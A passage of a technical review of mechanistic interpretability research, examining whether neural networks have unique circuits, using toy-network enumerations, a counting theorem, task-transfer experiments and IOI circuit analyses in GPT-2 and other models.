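| Formulas that fit perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Perfect alignments of formulas with neurons | 159 | 12 |

Some of these rivals differ less than one would expect from the totals. If a circuit works with or without a particular connection, the count includes both versions. Relabelling the neurons' states also increases the number of formulas. For example, two of the four formulas that fit the second network are "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as 1, so Dewhurst would call them one computation.

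Other differences are harder to dismiss. In the second network, two separate neurons each match the step "A or B" perfectly, so the test gives no reason to choose one over the other as the location of that step.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The interpretation counts are too low because the search in this experiment skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

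The researchers saw the opposite effect when they trained a network of fixed size on more logic gates at once. The counts fell up to four gates and then levelled off. Large language models have far more parts than these networks and also far more tasks, so the two effects oppose each other, and the experiment can't show which is stronger.

Méloux and colleagues also examined one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and has two layers of 128 neurons. They could exhaustively search only its narrow final layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This is good evidence that the problem can persist in a network that processes images, but the final layers are about as small as the XOR networks, and nobody can run the same count on a transformer.

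### Why a large network could have many circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect several circuits in large models as well. Suppose four edges add 4, 1, 3 and 2 to the score for the right answer, and the network gives that answer whenever the total is at least 5. The edges worth 4 and 1 are enough on their own, and so are the edges worth 3 and 2. These two circuits share no edges, so their edge overlap is 0.

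With enough edges, coincidences like this become unavoidable. There are six ways to keep two of the four edges. Their totals are whole numbers between 3 and 7, which leaves only five possible values, so at least two of the six pairs must have the same total. Chen and colleagues apply this counting argument to a transformer in four steps:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to each of the model's logits on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then the sum of the amounts from the edges it keeps.
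2. Divide the range of possible sums into small boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must fall into the same box, so their sums differ by at most δ on every logit.
3. If the average box holds more circuits than could all overlap heavily with one another, some pair in the same box must have low edge overlap.
4. Suppose the full model's top answer always leads by at least γ. If a circuit moves every logit by less than γ/2, the top answer stays the same and the circuit is as accurate as the full model.

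The condition for step 2 is

C(E, s) > (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

The left side is the number of ways to choose s edges out of E. The right side is the number of boxes. B is the most that any edge adds to or subtracts from a logit, and D is the total number of logits the researcher tracks across all prompts.

Chen and colleagues do not check this condition for a real model, and it is hard to meet. The proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each attention head and each MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2^156 circuits. A test with 100 prompts and two candidate names gives D = 200. Since each logit needs at least two boxes, the formula gives at least 2^200 boxes, far more than the number of circuits, so the argument guarantees nothing. A finer graph has many more circuits, but a larger set of prompts also adds boxes.

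There is a second gap between steps 2 and 4. The counting argument shows that two circuits are close to each other, but to be accurate, both must be close to the full model. If six edges each contributed 1, the full network's total of 6 would exceed the required 5. Any two separate pairs of edges would match each other exactly, but each pair would total only 2 and give the wrong answer. The theorem closes this gap by assuming that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's.

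The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful for sparse circuits. It is plausible for small changes to a network, but the two main circuits that Chen and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 keep less than 4% of the edges, which is a large change. The proof also omits the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream and so make one edge's effect depend on the others.

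The theorem covers accuracy and overlap but not completeness (whether the behaviour disappears without the circuit). Both circuits in the four-edge example fail that test. For instance, when the edges worth 4 and 1 are removed, the other two still reach 5. The two GPT-2 circuits do pass a version of the test, with accuracy falling to about chance. They must therefore differ from the four-edge example, perhaps because the few edges they share matter a great deal.

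The theorem is a possible explanation for multiple circuits, but nobody has shown that a real model meets its conditions. Méloux and colleagues' enumeration is stronger evidence that multiple explanations exist, though only for tiny networks.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

People who accept all these results still disagree about how much they matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, holding that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They call this the ur-explanation, an ideal account of what the model does on a given range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned, and they take it to be unique. They call a researcher's explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, and matching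 only the outputs is not enough.

Realists can use this standard to answer part of the enumeration. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, so its neurons may have had activations that never occur in the full network. The alignments are harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested them in the full network and still found several.

Realists also need to say what counts as a match between a step in a computation and an activation. This requires a map between them, and Sutter and colleagues' result shows that whether they match depends heavily on the choice of map. A complete list of a network's weights and activations would match the network perfectly and would be unique. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress what they explain, and a network might have several equally good compressions.

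Pragmatists doubt that uniqueness is worth pursuing. Méloux and colleagues present this as one reasonable response to their results. On this view, an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict and control a model, even if a different one would do as well. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. The comparison is weaker for neural networks, because two circuits that agree on a test set may disagree on the next prompt, while the two formulations agree on every case. People who want to control a model need to know which circuit to trust when they disagree.

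*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a statistical position between these two. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for running thousands of tests. The paper treats an explanation as an estimate, like the slope of a line fitted to data. Researchers have to state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

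On this account, realists and pragmatists can use the same methods. Realists want the one true algorithm, so they need evidence that singles it out. Having such evidence is called identifiability. Pragmatists can choose questions that suit their purpose, but once they have chosen, the network determines which explanations do best. This is close to the middle view of circuits, except that a fully specified problem may have several best answers.

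Simplicity, the usual tie-breaker, can't always decide between explanations that fit a network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so no general preference for simple explanations could favour either. For networks with redundant routes to the same output, the paper recommends asking more questions, especially about what happens under carefully chosen interventions. Asking fewer can't break a tie, because explanations that give correct answers to all the questions also give correct answers to any subset of them.

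In the four-edge network, for example, the circuit with edges worth 4 and 1 and the circuit with edges worth 3 and 2 are each enough to produce the right answer. But neither is enough to predict how much ablating a single edge lowers the network's total. Ablating the edge worth 3 lowers it from 10 to 7, but the first circuit doesn't contain that edge, so anyone relying on it would expect no change. The second circuit is wrong about the edge worth 4 in the same way. Only a description with all four edges gives the right result for every ablation, so asking about ablations does lead to a unique explanation, but it is the whole network.

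## Experiments that redraw the boundaries of the task

Counting arguments and toy networks show that one network can contain several good circuits, but they don't show how much the description of a task matters in a working language model. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the description. They can merge two tasks into one, split one task into several, or compare the circuits for tasks that have little in common.

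### Two tasks in one search

Rai and colleagues first merged two clearly different tasks, addition and entity binding. The addition task used prompts such as "10 + 50 =". Entity binding means keeping track of which object is in which container. A typical prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the", and the right answer is "key".

One experiment ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 addition prompts, then with 600 box prompts, then with 300 of each. Each run kept the top 5% of edges and measured faithfulness on new prompts from both tasks.

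| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit performs poorly on the other task. On the box prompts, the addition circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. But the mixed search found one circuit that works for both tasks and beats the dedicated circuit on entity binding. Someone who saw only this circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it performs two unrelated tasks.

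The mixed circuit's edges come almost entirely from the two single-task circuits. Of these edges, 28% are in both circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits have the same number of edges, the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit. It is just as faithful on addition as the addition circuit, so most of the addition circuit's edges were either unnecessary or replaceable, and a 5% budget leaves plenty of room for a second task.

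Averaging scores across tasks makes this kind of merger easy. Suppose one edge scores 8 on addition prompts and 0 on box prompts, while another scores 0 and 6. Over an even mixture they average 4 and 3, so a cut-off of 2 keeps both. But if the number of edges is limited and one task's scores are much larger than the other's, its edges can fill the whole circuit. This may have happened when Rai and colleagues repeated the search with plain EAP and got a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

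That was one of two exceptions among the nine pairs of tasks they tried with plain EAP. With EAP-IG, the merger worked for all ten pairs across three models. It also worked in GPT-2 small with exact edge patching, which uses no gradients. The mixture doesn't have to be even. When they mixed IOI with a task about repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, IOI prompts needed to make up only 30% of the data for the circuit to do 88% as well on IOI as a dedicated one.

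A realist about circuits can accept all this and say that the search returned the union of two real circuits, but then needs a criterion other than faithfulness for deciding how many circuits there are.

### One task in several versions

An ordinary task might also be a mixture. The usual IOI dataset, for instance, combines sentences that begin "When Mary and John" with ones that begin "When John and Mary". Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks to look for such hidden divisions. Some IOI variants add a third person or replace the names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". The entity-binding variants change the number of boxes or the position queried in a list of eight. The addition variants add a third number or put the sum into words.

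They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. The shortfall from variant i to variant j is

[faithfulness of j's own circuit on j] − [faithfulness of i's circuit on j]

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor, estimated by resampling the test prompts. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. The comparisons included only variants that differ in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across the three models.

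| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last-box circuit. But the last-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, higher than the first-box circuit's 0.80. Rai and colleagues suggest that the last-box mechanism may include the first-box mechanism and add to it, or that the two may be distinct and partly overlap.

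Another possibility is that the search did a poor job on one of the variants. In the same model, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scores only 0.41 on such lists, and between 0.40 and 0.47 on lists of four to eight. It counts as failing to transfer to the longer lists, even though its score barely changes with length. The circuit found on lists of eight scores 1.55 on lists of three. This looks like a weak circuit and a strong one, with little sign of two mechanisms. The 86 one-way pairs are therefore weak evidence that these tasks divide into parts.

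The seven pairs that fail in both directions are better evidence, especially because three of them involve the same change from names to letter labels in IOI, each in a different model. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scores 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. The letters circuit scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. Some of the other failures are slight. In Qwen, the last-box circuit scores 0.92 on questions about the fourth box, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-box circuit, a gap that barely exceeds the noise floor. That gap alone is not a good reason to conclude that the fourth box needs a different mechanism.

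The results also change gradually with box position. In Qwen, the edge overlap between circuits is 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and falls to 0.41 between the first and last. Transfer also weakens with distance. Even if the model handles the two ends of the list differently, there is no obvious position where it switches from one mechanism to the other.

### Why sequence completion stayed in one piece

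In sequence completion, the model has to continue a repeated list. After "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam", the next word is "Rachel". In the harder variants, "Sam" comes before "Rachel" in one list and before "Tom" in another, so the model has to check the earlier names too. All nine pairs transferred in both directions.

A plausible explanation is that the model does much the same thing in every variant, finding the earlier match and copying what followed it. But Rai and colleagues tried few ways of splitting the task. They varied only how much of the sequence the model has to match, not the wording or the kind of token.

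Makou and colleagues changed the tokens in a very similar copying task. They grouped tokens into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a control group, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed between bands and were larger for rare tokens, but they were less specialised than these differences suggested. When the researchers tested the circuits on one another's inputs, edges found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

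They also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. Their transfer test could have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, but a large division between bands is unlikely. Copying therefore seems to persist when either the tokens or the match length changes, even though the lists of edges differ.

### What transfer tests can't separate

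A transfer can fail because of how researchers ran the search. The noise floor in Rai and colleagues' test accounts for variation in the sample of test prompts, but it keeps the circuit fixed, so it leaves out noise in the search. The search is noisy enough that circuits from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlap by only 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of edges of that size. A circuit can also fail when the edges it needs rank just below the 5% cut-off.

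The contrasting prompts may also explain why the circuits differ. For IOI with two people, Rai and colleagues made the contrast by replacing the second "John" with a new name. With three people, they replaced two names. The two searches therefore differ in more than the number of people, and changing the contrast alone can change the circuit, as in the five-edge example. The box positions give a cleaner comparison because the contrast is always made the same way, by replacing the letter in the question with one that isn't in the list.

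A circuit may also do worse on harder prompts because the full model does worse on them. GPT-2 small gives the right answer about 99% of the time on prompts with two people, but only 61% of the time on prompts with three.

Edge overlap doesn't resolve these doubts. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an edge overlap of only 0.36, which is lower than the overlap in six of the seven pairs where each circuit fails on the other's prompts. Yet each addition circuit does as well on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts.

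Successful transfer is also ambiguous. In the mixing experiment, the mixed circuit works on both addition and entity binding because it contains much of what each task needs. If a circuit for one variant works on another, the two variants may share a mechanism, or the circuit may contain a separate mechanism for each. Rai and colleagues also group prompts by their attribution scores before searching for circuits, but their transfer tests depend on variants that people thought of in advance.

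### Circuits that belong to every task

Li and Subramani studied whether a circuit is specific to its task and whether it stays the same across examples. Their tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

They measured consistency by reuse, which is the average share of an example's circuit, Cᵢ, that belongs to the task's circuit, S (the nodes found in at least half of the examples' circuits):

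reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To measure specificity, they ablated one task's circuit at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap for task A is

[drop on A from ablating A's circuit] − [average drop on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits]

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other five circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point. Every test used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one.

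| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, whereas circuits of neurons are task-specific but inconsistent across examples. The type of ablation doesn't explain this contrast, since replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons. For most tasks, ablating the EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and blocks, which suggests that these parts are necessary for the task, though they are also necessary for the other tasks.

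In the two Gemma models, the cut-off almost guarantees a lack of specificity. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of their EAP-IG circuits. Each model has 26 MLP blocks, and the cut-off keeps the top 10% of nodes, or about 24. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 must share at least 22, an overlap of at least 0.85, whatever the tasks are. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

This also affects the earlier comparison, in which circuits of heads and blocks overlapped less between the two methods (0.23) than between two tasks (0.56). The Gemma models raise the average for tasks, with overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00. In the base Llama model, the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani list imply an overlap between tasks of about 0.35, which is within the range for overlap between methods in the two Llama models (0.15 to 0.45).

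The two methods also patch in opposite directions. EAP-IG estimates the effect of putting contrasting activations into the clean run, and RelP estimates the effect of putting clean activations into the contrasting run. The comparison is good evidence that the method matters a lot, but weaker evidence that it matters more than the task.

### Wrong tasks or wrong units?

The lack of specificity could come from how the tasks are defined. "Boolean logic" and "indirect object identification" are human labels, and a model's computation may not be divided that way. The units could also be too large. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so the same block could appear in the circuits for two tasks that use entirely different neurons within it.

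The results of switching from blocks to neurons favour the second explanation. With the same tasks, models and search method, the specificity gap under EAP-IG rose from 0.7 to 29.4 points. If the tasks were simply bad categories, smaller units should not have separated them so well.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found further evidence that blocks are too large a unit for telling circuits apart. In five models of two to eight billion parameters, they compared tasks that test grammar and word meaning with tasks such as IOI, comparing years, and recalling capital cities. For each task, they looked for the circuit with the fewest edges that had a faithfulness of at least 85%. Every circuit included every MLP block, but the median overlap in edges between tasks was only 0.11. Their models and tasks differ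 from Li and Subramani's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but heavy overlap isn't inevitable in language models.

Smaller units still don't fully support the task categories. If "addition" or "IOI" named a single mechanism that blocks were too coarse to show, circuits of neurons should have been both specific and consistent, but their reuse was only 3.9%. The cut-off may be part of the reason, since 10% of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 per example, and many of them may do very little. However, neurons had much lower reuse than heads and blocks even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%.

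A circuit made of the components that recur across a task's examples can leave out the ones that produce the answer, as happened with IOI. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each IOI example in Gemma 2 2B, using entries from sparse autoencoders (latents) as nodes, and 256 latents appeared in at least half of these circuits. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top latents made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary from one example to the next.

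Large nodes are also unlikely to explain the split between names and letters in IOI. Rai and colleagues used attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and nodes this coarse tend to make different computations look alike. Failures that appear despite this are a reason to doubt that IOI is one task for the model.

It isn't clear what the better categories would be. Hanna and colleagues grouped their tasks by edge overlap and then by how well each circuit performs the other tasks, and got different groups. By overlap, three grammar tasks, including one that asks for the plural of an invented word ("First, there was one trult. Now there are two"), join the year-comparison task before they join the other language tasks. By performance, all five tasks about grammar and word meaning form their own group, but the differences are small. The median faithfulness of one such task's circuit on another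 is 0.11, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the two kinds of task.

Li and Subramani also suggest that the overlap may not be a fault, because models might benefit from parts that serve many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appear in the circuits for all six tasks. One of these heads attends mostly to the digits in addition problems, to the true and false terms in Boolean logic, and to the names in IOI. It belongs in all three circuits, but a list of nodes can't show how its role differs between them.

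## Experiments that seek a second circuit for the same task

A task may have several circuits. Repeated searches often return different edges, but they would find a very different circuit only by chance. Chen and colleagues looked for one deliberately by making a search avoid the edges it had already found.

### Searching with a penalty for overlap

These experiments search for a sheaf, a subgraph that can do the task by itself when zeros replace everything outside it. An ordinary circuit often receives useful information from the rest of the network. For example, when the activations outside it come from a contrasting prompt, they may still indicate that a name comes next.

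Like Edge Pruning, the search learns an inclusion score between 0 and 1 for each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges. It minimises

fidelity loss + λ₁ × sparsity loss + λ₂ × completeness loss + λ₃ × overlap loss

The first term is low when the sheaf gives the right answers, the second when it is small, and the third when the rest of the network fails without it. The fourth term is new:

overlap loss = (1/|E|) × [sum of the inclusion scores of edges in earlier sheaves]

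where |E| is the number of edges in the graph. Reusing an old edge therefore costs more than using a new one.

For indirect object identification (IOI), this produced sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the other name on every test prompt. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 46 edges for two random sets of those sizes. The theorem about sums of edge effects suggests that overlap should be low, but the penalty matters too, since two searches without it gave sheaves that overlap by 18.5%. The sheaves differ more in their edges than in their nodes, which overlap by 64.2%, although two random sets of nodes of those sizes would already overlap by about 54%.

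Chen and colleagues then ran the search twenty times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in all twenty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core.

The same numbers can also be read as evidence that the sheaves share a small core. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The shared set shrank to 11 edges by the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there while the total number of edges across sheaves kept growing. A core of about this size can be enough for most prompts, since an 11-edge intersection of separately found sheaves gets over 90% of them right by itself. Edge overlap counts every edge equally, so two sheaves with the same 11 vital edges and 900 replaceable ones each can still have an overlap close to zero.

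How much the circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss that covered only the task's answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 0.064. With a loss that covered the model's whole distribution over next words, the lowest overlap was 0.34. They suggest that the broader loss keeps edges that have little to do with the task. But the higher overlap is also roughly what the middle view predicts, because a more fully specified behaviour should leave fewer circuits to choose from.

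### A core of three edges

Starting from the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the smallest subgraph that still worked. They ended up with three edges in a single chain:

input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. The second edge feeds only the values. The chain alone gets 86.7% of prompts right. Removing these edges lowers the sheaves' average accuracy to 52.3%, and when the search couldn't use them, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy.

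Chen and colleagues split the IOI prompts by word order. The correct name comes first in one half ("Mary and John", then "John gave") and second in the other. For each half, the search found accurate sheaves that avoid all three core edges and use less than 3.5% of the graph. They conclude that the core seems essential only when IOI is treated as one task.

But splitting the prompts also makes the task easier. If the right name always comes first in one half, a sheaf can output the first name without detecting which name repeats. Running each sheaf on the other half's prompts would test for this, because a sheaf that always outputs the first name would get nearly all of them wrong.

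Chen and colleagues also cut the core's edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges cut from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input → first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block → head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 → output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They take this as evidence that no single edge is indispensable. But the result is strange for a chain, where the first cut should break the connection and a second should change nothing. Here the first cut does almost no harm and the second does severe damage.

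The edges also belong to other routes. For example, head 10.7 feeds the MLP block in its own layer and everything in the last layer, so its values can still affect the output after someone cuts its direct edge to it. But it is hard to see why any two cuts should lead to almost the same accuracy. That accuracy is also well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the damaged model favors the wrong name more often than the right one. Someone should repeat this test, and record both names' logits after each cut, before anyone relies on the result.

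### A head that usually favours the wrong name

Head 10.7 is an odd centre for an IOI circuit because it is one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues classed as negative name movers, which push the model away from the right name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why head 10.7 does this. If earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit, which keeps the model from copying too confidently. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it.

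The three edges suggest how the same head can pick "Mary" when it works almost alone. The head's queries and keys receive only zeros, so it attends equally to every position in the prompt. If it still suppresses whatever it attends to, it suppresses "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary", which appears once. Suppose each occurrence lowers a name's logit by 1. The chain then puts "Mary" at −1 and "John" at −2, a logit difference of 1 in favor of "Mary".

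This explanation is inferred from the wiring and the head's known behaviour, but it is easy to test. Wang and colleagues' confusing prompts add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so both names occur twice. The full model still prefers the right name on 77% of those prompts. If the chain only counts names, it should do no better than chance on them.

If the explanation is correct, the three-edge sheaf is an artefact of zero ablation. Its method depends on ablated activations being set to zero, and it uses a head that reduces the intact model's preference for the right answer. The sheaf consists of real edges and solves the task accurately, but neither fact is evidence that GPT-2 small completes these sentences by counting names.

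Setting activations to zero can also make parts look more relevant to a question than they are. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. These activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. The model needs this nearly constant signal to answer well, but the tests give no evidence that it carries information about any particular city.

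Replacing the ablated activations with those from another ordinary input would have exposed this problem, but the result would then depend on which input is chosen. A stricter test searches adversarially for an ablation that breaks the candidate circuit.

### Backups and the Hydra effect

When a behaviour persists after a circuit is removed, another part of the network may have been contributing all along, or may have started only after the removal. Wang and colleagues thought their backup name movers started after the removal, because these heads took over the copying once the main name movers were gone. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) connects this takeover to the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate for an ablated head or layer (the mythical Hydra grew new heads when one was cut off).

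They compare it to a standard puzzle about causation in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, removing her throw does make a difference.

Researchers can patch a head while pinning some later parts of the network to their original activations, so that those parts can't compensate. Without pinning, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the main ones. When they averaged over different choices of parts to pin, the main name movers had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

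The backups' score of 0.74 is surprising because heads that act only after damage should have little effect when patched in an otherwise intact model. Either some of these heads already contribute, or their activations from the other prompt push the model towards the wrong name. The distinction between backups and ordinary parts may not be sharp.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues built these ideas into a search method called JuntaLearner. It patches whole sets of heads, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them, and can pin later heads. Shrinking the sets improved every score in all three models, compared with patching one head at a time throughout the search. Pinning every eligible head lowered all the scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the effect of removing the circuit more specific to the task but lowered the other scores.

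Researchers can also find two circuits for the same task because they search by different criteria. JuntaLearner mostly looks for heads whose removal destroys a behaviour, while another method, MAttr, looks for parts that preserve it. Across 15 combinations of model and task, MAttr's circuits preserved the behaviour better in eight, and removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in 12. Neither result implies that the model has a second way to do the task.

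Some apparent self-repair occurs without a backup head. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the score and head 10.7 subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the name mover leaves head 10.7 with nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, although no other head has copied the name. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of self-repair in one narrow task to this effect.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

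| Explanation | Role in the intact network | What happens when someone ablates the first circuit |
|---|---|---|
| True redundancy | Both circuits do the task | The other circuit still does it |
| Backup | The backup does little | The backup becomes more active and takes over |
| Less suppression | A head holds the right answer back | The head eases off, so the score falls less than expected |
| Artefact of ablation | The second circuit may play no such role | The result changes with the type of ablation |

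Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves are not backups, because all of them are active when the model runs normally. But they test a sheaf by setting over 95% of the edges to zero, and its accuracy after that much damage doesn't show what it does in the intact model.

The sheaves' completeness scores are also evidence against true redundancy. Removing the first sheaf removes only 96 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%. If the second sheaf worked independently of the first, the model should still do well, unless the rest of the network interferes.

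### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about circuits with different edges. Makou and colleagues found that their copying circuits varied with token frequency but seemed to do the same job. They call this phantom specialization. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* found circuits that don't seem interchangeable.

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts documenting the same model under the EU's AI Act would describe it the same way. The study crosses seven choices, including the search objective, the type of ablation, the contrasting prompts and the score, and takes every option from published code.

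| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying from a repeated sequence | IOI |
| What varied | Token frequency and the sample of prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561, from 15,840 combinations |
| Edge overlap | Average of 0.37 to 0.76 between frequency bands | Median of 0.04 |
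| Main test | Whether edges from one band help on other bands | Whether circuits get the same prompts right |
| Result | 81% to 97% of the benefit carries over | Agreement barely above chance |

Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all bands, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on other bands) / (gain on the edges' own band)

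In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 on other bands and 0.756 on the edges' own band, so the efficiency was 0.97. The measure can also detect a real difference, since the efficiency between rules was −0.06 in the small transformers trained to follow two rules.

They describe the added edges as specific to one band, but in all five models, adding them closes the whole gap on that band between the common edges and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the common set, including many that several bands share and that would be expected to help those bands. The result still shows that a circuit found on one band mostly works on the others.

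In the four larger models, their activation swaps worked best late in the network, at the position where the model makes its prediction. The model has probably computed the answer by then, so the swaps may only transfer a finished answer, which wouldn't show which route had produced it.

Mahale instead recorded which prompts each circuit got right and compared the circuits using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

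If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of prompts, which gives a kappa of 0. With the same accuracies, agreement on 91% of prompts gives a kappa of 0.5. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015.

Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from differences in circuit quality. A third of Mahale's circuits have only ten edges, and circuits that small are right about 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between two names. Circuits that fail at the task can't show whether the model has one mechanism for it or several. Makou and colleagues chose a cut-off that kept their circuits accurate, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When they tried EAP-IG, an attribution method from the same family as Mahale's,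 the circuits it found did far worse than their own circuits of the same size.

Poor circuits can't be the whole explanation, because Mahale's kappa stays below 0.05 even for large circuits that are right 95% of the time. But Makou and colleagues' results may be quite similar on this measure, the only one the two studies share. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies range from 88% to 96%, so unrelated errors alone would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%.

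Low agreement on errors is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Two searches could each find most of the same mechanism but miss different edges, and the resulting circuits could then fail on different prompts. A better comparison would keep only accurate circuits, match them for size, and test whether one circuit's intermediate activations work in the other. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, one of the models Makou and colleagues used, which would remove one difference between the two studies.

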